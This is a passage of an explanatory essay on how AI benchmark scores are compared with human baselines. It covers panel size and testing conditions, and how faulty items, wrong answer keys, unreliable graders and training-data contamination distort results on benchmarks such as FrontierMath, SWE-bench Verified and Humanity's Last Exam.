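The effort that models need also varies enormously, even among problems that previously had the same human score of zero. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and that another 27% settled special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, at a cost that the paper puts very roughly at $100 to $1,000. By contrast, Quanta Magazine reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow,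 can break down.

Sometimes people fail because they are looking for something that doesn't exist. Of the 372 results, 78 were counterexamples, so anyone who had tried to prove those statements could not have succeeded. Leech and colleagues also give an older example. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given equation of a certain kind has a whole-number solution. Nobody found one, and in 1970 a proof showed that no such method can exist.

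In 1969, Hilbert's problem was in much the same position as local smoothing in early 2026: excellent mathematicians had worked on it for decades and had only partial results. Hilbert's task turned out to be impossible, but local smoothing did not. Most of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried remain unsolved by both people and the model, and any of these may be possible or impossible. Unless a task has been proved impossible, human failure shows the limits of the people who tried, under the conditions they had, and does not set an upper bound for machines.

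## Which people, how many, and under what conditions?

The same test can produce very different human scores, depending on who takes it and how. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition, the average team solved 19% of the 23 problems. The average was about 50% on the eight problems that need only an undergraduate's background knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. Those eight may be inherently easier, but they also suited more participants' training.

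To interpret a model's low score against a human score, we need to know who took the test, what they were allowed to do, how many people attempted each item, and which number is reported as the group's score.

### Who is on the panel

Many researchers recruit through Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in studies. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) describes one such panel in unusual detail. The researchers recruited 162 US adults to attempt 100 puzzles each. Only 112 finished, and the researchers kept the results of 104, who solved 90.5% of the puzzles.

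People who find a test hard may be more likely to give up, so leaving them out can raise the human baseline. If the 58 people who dropped out or were excluded had averaged 60%, the whole group would have averaged about 80%. A model that scored 85% would then be above the average recruit but below the published baseline.

Training also affects human scores. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive capabilities, used three panels of 12 people: high-school students, PhD students, and IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. A gap between such groups can show that doing well on a test requires training, as the gap between GPQA's experts and non-experts did. But groups this small can reveal only large gaps. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, two groups of 12 must differ by more than 8 points before we can rule out chance at the usual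 95% level.

Some panels are neither experts nor ordinary members of the public. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited its fact-checkers from a pool of Prolific workers with experience testing AI models. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the ARC-AGI-2 technical report reveals little about its 407 participants, which makes it hard to say which humans the models have surpassed.

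People, like models, can have seen an item before. Epoch AI had to remove one problem from its competition because a participant had written it.

### Time, tools, attempts and pay

*HumanVQA* provides the best measurement of how much conditions matter. It gave 960 questions about images to 153 people, varying how long they saw the image and whether they read the question first. Each question in the main study had two options, so guessing would score 50%.

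| How long people saw the image | When they first saw the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before the image | 81.0% |

The researchers also tested 20 models on the same questions. Thirteen scored higher than people who had only glimpsed the image, but only six scored higher than people who had read the question first and taken their time. Whether the other seven of those thirteen did better than people therefore depends on the viewing conditions. The effect of these conditions can be larger on a single question. On one, all five people who tried it under the easiest conditions got it right, compared with one of six after a glimpse.

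Even the easiest conditions held people back on some items. V\*, one of the ten benchmarks in the study, asks about small details in large images. Its makers reported a human score of 98.95%, but people in *HumanVQA* scored 60.6% at best. The two scores cover different sets of items and answer formats, but much of the gap is likely due to *HumanVQA* showing people the images at a fixed size, with no way to zoom in. On one V\* item, 13 of 14 models that read the image and question together answered correctly, while at most two of five people did under any condition, probably because the screen limited what they could see.

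Rules about tools vary just as widely. *AwarenessBench* allowed pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but no search engines or chatbots. The fact-checkers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, and averaged about three minutes per item. If such a panel solves an item, that shows the item is solvable, but we can't tell how much of the panel's score is due to its software.

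The number of attempts can matter as much as the time limit. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, people had two minutes per puzzle and could submit up to four answers, and were told after each one whether it was wrong. In a companion study, 417 people reached a final score of 92.3%, but 11–24% of their correct answers, depending on the type of puzzle variation, came after at least one rejected attempt. Counting only first attempts would lower the score to roughly 70–82%, which is the fairer comparison for a model that gets one attempt.

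Researchers know less about the effect of pay. The puzzle study paid $12 plus 10 cents per correct answer, and *AwarenessBench* paid a flat $70 for up to five hours' work that passed its quality checks. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI, found that only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected their results. The few experiments that varied incentives found an effect under some conditions but not others.

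Incentives can also change which items people try. In the FrontierMath competition, teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved, one for each general problem, and an extra point for each subject in which they solved at least one problem. This gave teams a reason to try problems in several subjects, even if they could have solved more by concentrating on one. In the human baseline, a problem that a team skipped counts the same as one it tried and failed to solve.

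### How many people are enough?

The number of people needed depends on whether we want to know about a single item or the average score. For a single item, let *p* be the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group can solve it. If *n* people try it independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that one person solves the item | All 3 fail | All 10 fail | All 30 fail | All 100 fail |
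|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

A panel of ten will miss an item 11% of the time if one person in five can solve it, and 60% of the time if one in twenty can. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that an item is unsolvable. They are compatible, at the 95% level, with any solve rate *p* up to about 26%. We would need 59 people to have a 95% chance of at least one success on an item that one person in twenty can solve.

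The *n* in this formula is the number of people who attempted that item, which can be far smaller than the panel. *HumanVQA* had 153 participants, but in the main online study only four to nine people, typically six, saw each item under each condition. In the puzzle study, all 104 people attempted every puzzle, so a puzzle that nobody solved would have been very suspicious.

For an average score, the uncertainty depends on how much people differ. If *n* people's scores have a standard deviation *s*, the 95% interval for the mean is

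mean ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

where *t* is about 2 for large panels and 2.31 for a panel of nine. With nine people and a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval is 2.31 × 10/3, or about 8 points either way. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes roughly four times as many people.

Some researchers keep recruiting until the average stabilizes. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI agents playing a character stay consistent, recruited people for its human baseline in five waves, reaching totals of 20, 30, 41, 53 and 63. It stopped at 63 because no wave had produced a statistically significant change.

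This rule is much weaker than it sounds, because it compared each enlarged panel with the previous one, and most of the people were in both. In the last wave, the average of the ten new people would have had to differ from that of the other 53 by more than two standard deviations to produce a significant result. The panel would almost certainly have passed the test at 30 people as well. An interval for the mean would have been more informative.

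A larger panel doesn't correct biased recruitment, and might just give a more precise average for the wrong population. *PICon* used snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know, and acknowledges that this limits how representative its panel is.

### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, each with six options. Many are trick questions. Its creators wanted questions that ordinary people could answer and language models could not. The human baseline is 83.7%, from what SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* calls a "small sample of nine participants".

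According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, those nine people answered only some of the questions, while each model answers all of them five times. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reports that each person answered 25 randomly chosen questions, but it is a summary by a browser company that could not recheck its figures against the original. If that figure is right, the panel gave 225 answers, or about one per question. That may be enough to estimate an average, but we can learn almost nothing from it about any particular question.

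SimpleBench's public pages don't give the standard deviation of the nine scores, but 10 points is a reasonable guess. Even if all nine people were equally good, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points on 25 questions. With a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval for the human average runs from 76% to 91%.

This is precise enough for the benchmark's original claim. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, more than 30 points below the bottom of the interval. No plausible error in the human average could have closed that gap, so most people could evidently answer questions that the model could not.

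The later results are much harder to interpret:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, best model in November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Human average | 83.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, best model in September 2026 | 86.6% |

All four models fall within the interval for the human average. The best model passed the published baseline in 2026, but from November 2025 onwards, nine people were too few to show whether the best model at the time was better or worse than the average person. Distinguishing 86.6% from 83.7% would take nearly 50 people with the same spread of scores, even treating the model's score as exact.

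The human figure has also changed. In 2024 Philip, who created the benchmark, wrote in *Simple Bench*, an earlier version of the site, that English-speaking people could score 90% or more. That figure describes what people can achieve, while the later one is an average, so both could be right. But a model that scores 86.6% is below the first figure and above the second.

### Which number stands for the panel

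Suppose five people attempt the same ten items and solve 9, 7, 7, 6 and 1 of them. The top scorer misses one item, which one of the others solves.

| How to summarise the panel | Human score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 60% |
| Median | 70% |
| Best person | 90% |
| Items that at least one person solved | 100% |

A model that scores 65% is above the panel's mean but below its median, because one very low score pulled the mean down. The model also scores well below the best person, and at least one person on the panel solved each item it failed.

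Benchmarks use all of these summaries. SimpleBench reports the mean, while ARC Prize uses a pooled figure to show that the ARC-AGI-3 games are solvable and a median to judge efficiency. Epoch AI marks the top and average human participants on its chart for a card-game benchmark with 21 objectives, so readers can see where a model falls between them.

The best score and the pooled score, which counts an item as solved if anyone solves it, tend to rise as a panel grows, but the mean and median don't. If each person has an independent 30% chance of solving each item, three people together will solve about 66% of the items and ten will solve about 97%. For a comparison with an ordinary person, the median is usually the better choice because a few careless or exceptional people can't move it far.

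### What published baselines leave out

The choice of people, their number and the test conditions all affect the result, so a reader needs to know what they were. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues judged 113 human baselines from studies of large AI models against a framework they had drawn from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons, including the common claim that a model is "super-human". They also published the framework as a reporting checklist.

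*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists the main problems the review found. Samples were often small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit. People and models did not always take the same test, and researchers did not report the uncertainty in their results.

Other reviews show how common some of these omissions are. Of the roughly 450 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 146 had a human baseline, and just 16% used statistical tests or gave uncertainty estimates when comparing results. Of the 49 vision benchmark reports with a human baseline in the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 did not state how many people took part. One report gave a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. The studies may have been run carefully, but readers cannot check that without these details.

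*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) includes the human performance level and the score from random guessing among its 46 criteria for a good benchmark. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies and research groups, asks for more detail in reports on chemical and biological tests, where a comparison with experts may affect whether a company considers its model dangerous. It asks each report to state who the human participants were, how the testers recruited them, what time and resources they had, how they scored and how their test differed from the model's.

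A report without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could fully meet it with a panel of three people, as long as it reported the panel's size.

Companies' reports did not fully meet the standard when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many others were reported inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

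### Recalibrating to the world population

With better reporting, we would know who was on each panel, but scores from different panels would still be hard to compare. A score of 70% from graduate students and the same score from 15-year-olds mean quite different things. Romero and colleagues propose to put both on one scale by estimating how many people in the world could solve each item.

They define an item's difficulty level as

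*L* = −log*_B_*(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population on these items, so the researchers use a language model to estimate *p*. They start with questions from existing tests with known results for a group of people, such as the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS. They give the model the question, the correct answer, a description of the group and the group's success rate. The model then estimates the success rate for the world's population, allowing for age, schooling, language, and how much people forget after leaving school.

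Suppose 60% of a panel of graduate students can solve an item. A model that fails it looks weak compared with the panel. But if only 2% of the world's population could solve the item, its level is 1.7, and the model has failed at something that nearly everyone would fail. However, much of that difficulty might come from differences in schooling or language, and we can't tell from the estimate whether the item is sound.

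The researchers tested the method by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asking them to predict the results of the full sample. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the models' predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when the subgroup's own results were used as the prediction.

On TIMSS, the estimates had errors of 12 to 16 points and correlated only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true success rates. The subgroup's unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so using the language models made the estimates worse on this measure.

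Even the good result on ICAR came from using some test-takers' results to predict the average for all of them, which is much easier than predicting how billions of people who never took the test would do. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that their errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance, which is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the whole world.

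*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues) combined 20 datasets to test how well language models simulate people's answers and found their accuracy useful but modest. *HumanVQA* asked 12 models to predict what people would answer under particular viewing conditions, such as after a brief glimpse. The models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points between conditions, while people's changed by 14, and the predictions were no closer to the real answers. For now, an estimated world baseline can help researchers form hypotheses about difficulty, but its errors are too large to determine whether a particular model is above or below "human level".

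### Would an expert audit do instead?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, acknowledge that getting ethical approval, then recruiting and coordinating people, is far slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions. They still favour involving people, and suggest sharing infrastructure and running full studies only on systems close to release.

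If the aim is only to find out whether a benchmark's items are sound, an expert audit is probably a better use of the money than a human panel. An expert who checks the question and the answer key can explain what is wrong with an item, whereas a panel's failure to solve it doesn't show whether the item is faulty or just hard. FrontierMath is the clearest example, because the competition results could not show which of the unsolved problems were faulty, and only a later review found the errors.

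An audit can also take fairly little work. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes one in which a person who had not written or checked any of the benchmark's factual questions answered a random sample of 1,000. The answers matched the key 94.4% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the other 5.6% by hand and traced half to mistakes by that person or by the automatic grader. That left 28 questions, or 2.8% of the sample, with possible faults.

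But the cost argument is much stronger for experts than for ordinary people. In the puzzle study, the 104 people whose results counted received about $2,200 in total, or $22 per puzzle for 104 answers. Few experts would audit a puzzle properly for much less than $22. For FrontierMath, the organisers paid roughly $6,000 in prizes and attendance payments for 23 problems and got only eight team attempts at each.

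An audit also can't replace a baseline when the claim is about people. An expert can confirm that a SimpleBench question has one right answer, but not that 84% of people would find it. Experts who have seen the answer may underestimate how hard it was to reach, or accept a wrong key because its explanation sounds plausible. The best protection is to have them solve the item before they see the key, as OpenAI did. An audit done that way is also a small human baseline. For a benchmark that requires rare expertise, it makes sense to start with this kind of audit and pay for a larger panel only if the makers want to claim that models are better or worse than people.

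## How many failures come from faulty items?

Faulty items account for a larger share of a model's failures as its score rises. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and 100 of them have faults that make every answer fail. The table shows the share of failures these items cause for models of different strength.

| Sound items the model solves | Score | Failures | Share of failures on faulty items |
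|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 550 | 18% |
| 90% | 81% | 190 | 53% |
| 99% | 89% | 109 | 92% |

In general, if a share *f* of the items is faulty and the model solves a share *s* of the sound ones, the faulty share of its failures is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*))

The failures of strong models are therefore the best place to look for faulty items. This also means a few wrong answer keys can't explain a very low score. On this benchmark, a model that scores 5% has solved fewer than 6% of the sound items.

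The score ceiling, the highest score a perfect solver could expect, is 90% here. On a real benchmark, we have to estimate it from an audit.

### The ceiling of SWE-bench Verified

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 programming tasks, choosing those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

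In 49 of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code so that it reads the type labels programmers attach to their variables. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. A working solution without a function of that name fails because the tests stop with an error before they check anything.

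In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that the description never requested. One such task came from a change that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty and the score ceiling is about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A model that got this score without passing any faulty tasks would have failed only about 14 of the 418 sound ones, and 86% of its failures would have been on faulty tasks.

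This calculation assumes that the engineers were right, that the unaudited tasks don't reject correct work, and that faulty tasks are impossible to pass. The second assumption is fairly safe because o3 passed those tasks consistently, but the third turned out to be wrong.

### Scores above the ceiling

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting named `edit_only` in Django, a toolkit for building websites, but the task description doesn't explicitly include this requirement. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a setting with this name had appeared in Django around version 4.1.

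When a model solves a sound item, we usually can't tell whether it worked out the answer or remembered it. But if the item leaves out a necessary name, the model must have guessed the name or learned it elsewhere. A lucky guess could explain one such success, but luck is unlikely to explain 31. OpenAI took those 31 successes as a sign of contamination, meaning that the benchmark's tasks or solutions were in the model's training data.

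To test this more directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and solution, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 wrote out an exact fix from a fragment of the description. All three had evidently seen some of the tasks in training, but the test doesn't show how many of their passes depended on that.

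Later models scored well above 84%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026. This surprised a commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, who had expected scores to level off well below 100%. The commenter uses scores on this benchmark to estimate the length of task a model can complete half the time. This method gives 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method, because they thought such estimates meant little without knowing where scores would level off.

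Two months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0%, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (van Weelie, 2026). Even if both models solved all 418 sound tasks, Mythos Preview must also have passed about 52 of the 82 faulty ones, and Fable 5 must have passed 57.

Anthropic checked whether memorisation could explain Mythos Preview's results. *SWE-bench*, a page in a third-party summary of the company's report on the model, describes an automated auditor that estimated how likely the model was to have memorised each solution. The auditor looked for code and distinctive comments that matched the original, and discounted overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Another page, *Section 6*, reports that pass rates stayed stable however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect solutions, and concludes that contamination does not explain the gains.

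That is reasonable evidence about the benchmark as a whole, but it doesn't show how the model passed the faulty tasks. An auditor could easily miss a remembered name like `edit_only`, which is a single word in a long solution. Even a perfect filter might have little effect on the pass rate. If it drops suspect tasks from the count, removing 52 passed tasks from the 500 would lower the score only from 93.9% to 93.2%.

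The models may also have guessed some names from the conventions of the surrounding code, and the engineers may have been too quick to call some tasks nearly impossible. We can't tell how much each contributed. The 84% is best treated as an estimate for a solver who has only the information in the task and never guesses a hidden requirement.

### "Broken" can mean too easy

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited its 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents inspected the code for these, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew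 its recommendation.

Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. No model could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass.

Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy to pass. Their tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions pass, which raises scores. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The remaining broken tasks, which can reject correct work, make up about 25% of the benchmark by the engineers' count and 23% by the agents', so the score ceilings are about 75% and 77%.

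These figures are still below 80.3%, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 26 tasks that it should have failed by the agents' count, or at least 36 by the engineers' count. As with SWE-bench Verified, a solver can often pass a strict test by guessing or remembering what the test's author had in mind.

Other published error rates need the same caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in 2% of one mathematics benchmark and 42% of another, GSM8K. But the best models had already scored over 90% on GSM8K by 2024, so it must be possible to give the expected answer to most of its "invalid" questions. An error rate limits the achievable score only if the faults it counts cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

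### FrontierMath and the cost of a low estimate

The estimated error rate in FrontierMath rose about eightfold in less than two years. When the benchmark appeared, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson reported in *FrontierMath* (2024) that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 5% of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the review behind the June 2026 corrections found errors in 42% of problems. Errors were about as common in the hardest tier, Tier 4 (19 of 50 problems), as in the rest.

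The low early estimate led to a mistaken conclusion about what models could do. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), researchers ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. It solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once across all 32. The tested models together left 125 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 unsolved. Allowing for further runs, the researchers estimated that at most 70% of the problems were within reach. They assumed that 10% had errors, which was more than they knew of, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably beyond the models of the time.

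But if about a third of the problems had fatal errors, as the later review suggested, 70% is already slightly more than the share of sound problems, which leaves no sound problems that the models can't solve.

The researchers had also picked ten unsolved problems at random and given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and it solved none. Such repeated failure could mean that a problem is too hard or that its answer key is wrong. If a third of the 290 problems were fatally flawed and no model had matched a wrong key, about 97 of the 125 unsolved problems were faulty. Seven or eight of the ten would then have been faulty, and more attempts at those would not have helped.

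Individual corrections show how a model can lose credit for correct work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the company fixed the grading of one Tier 4 problem and the wording of another. GPT-5.2 Pro got both right after the fixes, and two problems are worth about four percentage points on a set of 48. In the public set, several models had correctly answered a problem as written, but its author had meant to ask something slightly different.

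If nearly every model fails the faulty items, a model's score is (1 − *f*) × *s*, where *f* is the share of faulty items and *s* is the model's score on the sound ones. The faults then lower every score by the same proportion and leave the order unchanged. This explains why the corrections raised scores but left the rankings much the same. The gaps between models also shrink, so with a third of the items faulty, a real difference of 9 points appears as 6. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Both scores are far above the old ceiling set by the faulty items.

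The first reviewers probably missed so many errors because finding one can take as much work as solving the problem. By 2026, reviewers could use models that could solve many of the problems. OpenAI similarly says of its coding audits that better models have made faults much easier to find.

### How many failures did the faults cause?

A model that fails a faulty item might have failed a corrected version too, because the item may be too hard for it. To tell which failures the faults caused, we need to correct the items and run the same models again.

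*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts then used the first group's judgments and the models' attempts to decide which questions to keep unchanged. They kept 668.

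For the questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams each proposed a correction, and the experts chose one or combined the two. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them.

One question involved a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small model proposes words and a large one accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the large model would accept the proposals if both models were identical. The answer key gave less than 100%, because computer chips' calculations differ by tiny amounts. But the question was about the method itself, for which the right answer is exactly 100%.

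The researchers then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. In the table, "repaired questions" are those in which the experts changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
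| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The 1,143 revised questions include many where only the explanation was wrong, which doesn't affect scores. We can estimate what share of the text questions had faults that did affect scores by dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the repaired questions. For GPT-5.2, this is 9.95/38.04, or 26%, and the figure is almost the same for most of the other models. So about a quarter of the text questions had an error in the question or answer that the experts could repair.

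These faults caused a much smaller share of the failures. GPT-5.2 failed about 67% of the questions before the repairs and 57% afterwards, so the repairs removed 15% of its failures. For the other models, they removed between 11% and 15%. The models still got about half of the repaired questions wrong, so Humanity's Last Exam was hard for them even with correct questions and answer keys.

The true effect of the faults could be larger, because some of the 689 uncertain questions are probably faulty too. It could also be smaller, because the review process is better at finding errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them. The reviewers paid special attention to questions on which models disagreed with the answer key and used models to suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

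### When the grader is wrong

Grading can also make an item faulty, even if the question and the key are correct. This is a particular risk when a language model grades by comparing each answer with the key. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied this with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 problems from mathematics competitions. They first repaired the text of 647 problems and set aside 247 problems that didn't suit this kind of grading, such as those asking for a proof. Then they had two graders mark the same answers: Omni-Judge, which the benchmark's makers had trained for the purpose, and the more capable GPT-5 mini.

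The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 came from errors in the benchmark. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case, the model's answer and the key were the same fraction, but only one was in simplest form.

The choice of grader also changed the ranking of the five models tested, with Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini was the grader. On the hardest quarter of the problems, one model's score was 12 points lower with Omni-Judge. GPT-5's overall score hardly changed despite the 338 disagreements, because Omni-Judge's mistakes in GPT-5's favour roughly balanced those against it. A total score can therefore look reliable even when the grader has marked hundreds of answers wrongly.

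A better grader doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*² exactly. The key lists four pairs, none containing a number larger than 3. But 9 and 2 also work, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 described all the solutions correctly, but GPT-5 mini marked its answer wrong because it was instructed to trust the key.

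Omni-MATH contains another example of contamination exposed by a faulty item. One question asks for the smallest positive whole number that doesn't appear in any problem at a particular competition in November 2023. Nobody could work this out without the competition papers, but GPT-5 answered correctly.

### Puzzles with no solution

In the faulty items described so far, a correct answer exists but does not get credit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* instead had no solution. The published comment on the study was right that these should not be scored as failures, but this invalidates less of the study than it may seem to.

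Shojaee and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs of people, although a two-seat boat can take them across in 11 moves. The impossible crossings begin at six pairs, so they can't have caused that failure. Deleting them all would remove the results for the largest puzzles but leave the failures on smaller ones.

The study's other three puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, and a task of rearranging stacks of blocks, have solutions at every size, so the objection doesn't affect them. Shojaee and colleagues found that models reasoned less once puzzles became hard enough, and saw this as a sign of a limitation. On large crossings that can't be solved, though, giving up early may be the best thing to do. The finding still needs another explanation on the solvable puzzles. The comment also argued that some solutions were too long for the models' output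 limits, but that concerns how the researchers ran the test.

The researchers could have found the impossible crossings before running any model. A puzzle with six pairs has at most 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements, because each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank. A computer can search all of them in well under a second.

No such check exists for unsolved mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its benchmark of open problems often asks for a mathematical object with certain properties. A program can check an object that a model submits, but usually can't check a claim that no such object exists. A model that correctly concluded that none exists would get no credit, as in the Apple study. Unlike that study, Epoch AI tells readers to expect this. It roughly estimates that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable, so the highest possible score is somewhere between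 60% and 90%.

### How reliable are the audits?

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 had failed at least some of the time. This is an efficient way to find correct answers marked wrong, but it can't find wrong answers marked right, because those count as passes. Correcting only the first kind of error raises scores, sometimes above the model's real ability.

Suppose a model can do 70% of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks. The tests for 30 tasks reject all solutions, and the tests for another 70 accept anything. If the model's ability is the same on all three groups, it passes 630 of the 900 sound tasks, none of the 30 and all of the 70. Its score is 70%, which is correct. Auditors then check only its failures, and they find and repair the 30 strict tests. The model now passes 21 of those tasks, which raises its score to 72.1% and makes the benchmark less accurate.

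One protection is to publish enough for readers to see what the audit changed. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the audit's results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful for models above the estimated ceiling, since it would show how they do on tasks with no known faults.

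How an audit is done matters as much as which items it covers. Human attempts are a weak way to find faults in very hard items, as the FrontierMath competition showed, because people fail sound items too. Expert review is better, but it can still miss a great deal. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 500 tasks in 2024 after three software engineers had independently checked each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks were among those 500. A test that requires a particular function name can look reasonable to someone reading the original solution, which uses that name. The engineers in the 2026 audit had a reason to suspect faults, because they were reviewing tasks that a capable model had repeatedly failed.

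AI-assisted review is cheaper than review by engineers, and in the SWE-Bench Pro audit it found about four fifths as many broken tasks. It was weakest on tests that accept incomplete work, reporting fewer than half as many as the engineers did. Those tests inflate scores, so relying on AI review alone could introduce the same bias as auditing only failures.

It is also possible to look for faults without reading the items at all. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by their overall performance on a benchmark and had each one answer every item 20 times. On a sound item, stronger models should succeed at least as often as weaker ones. The method finds the closest set of success rates that never falls as the models get stronger, and measures how far the real results are from it:

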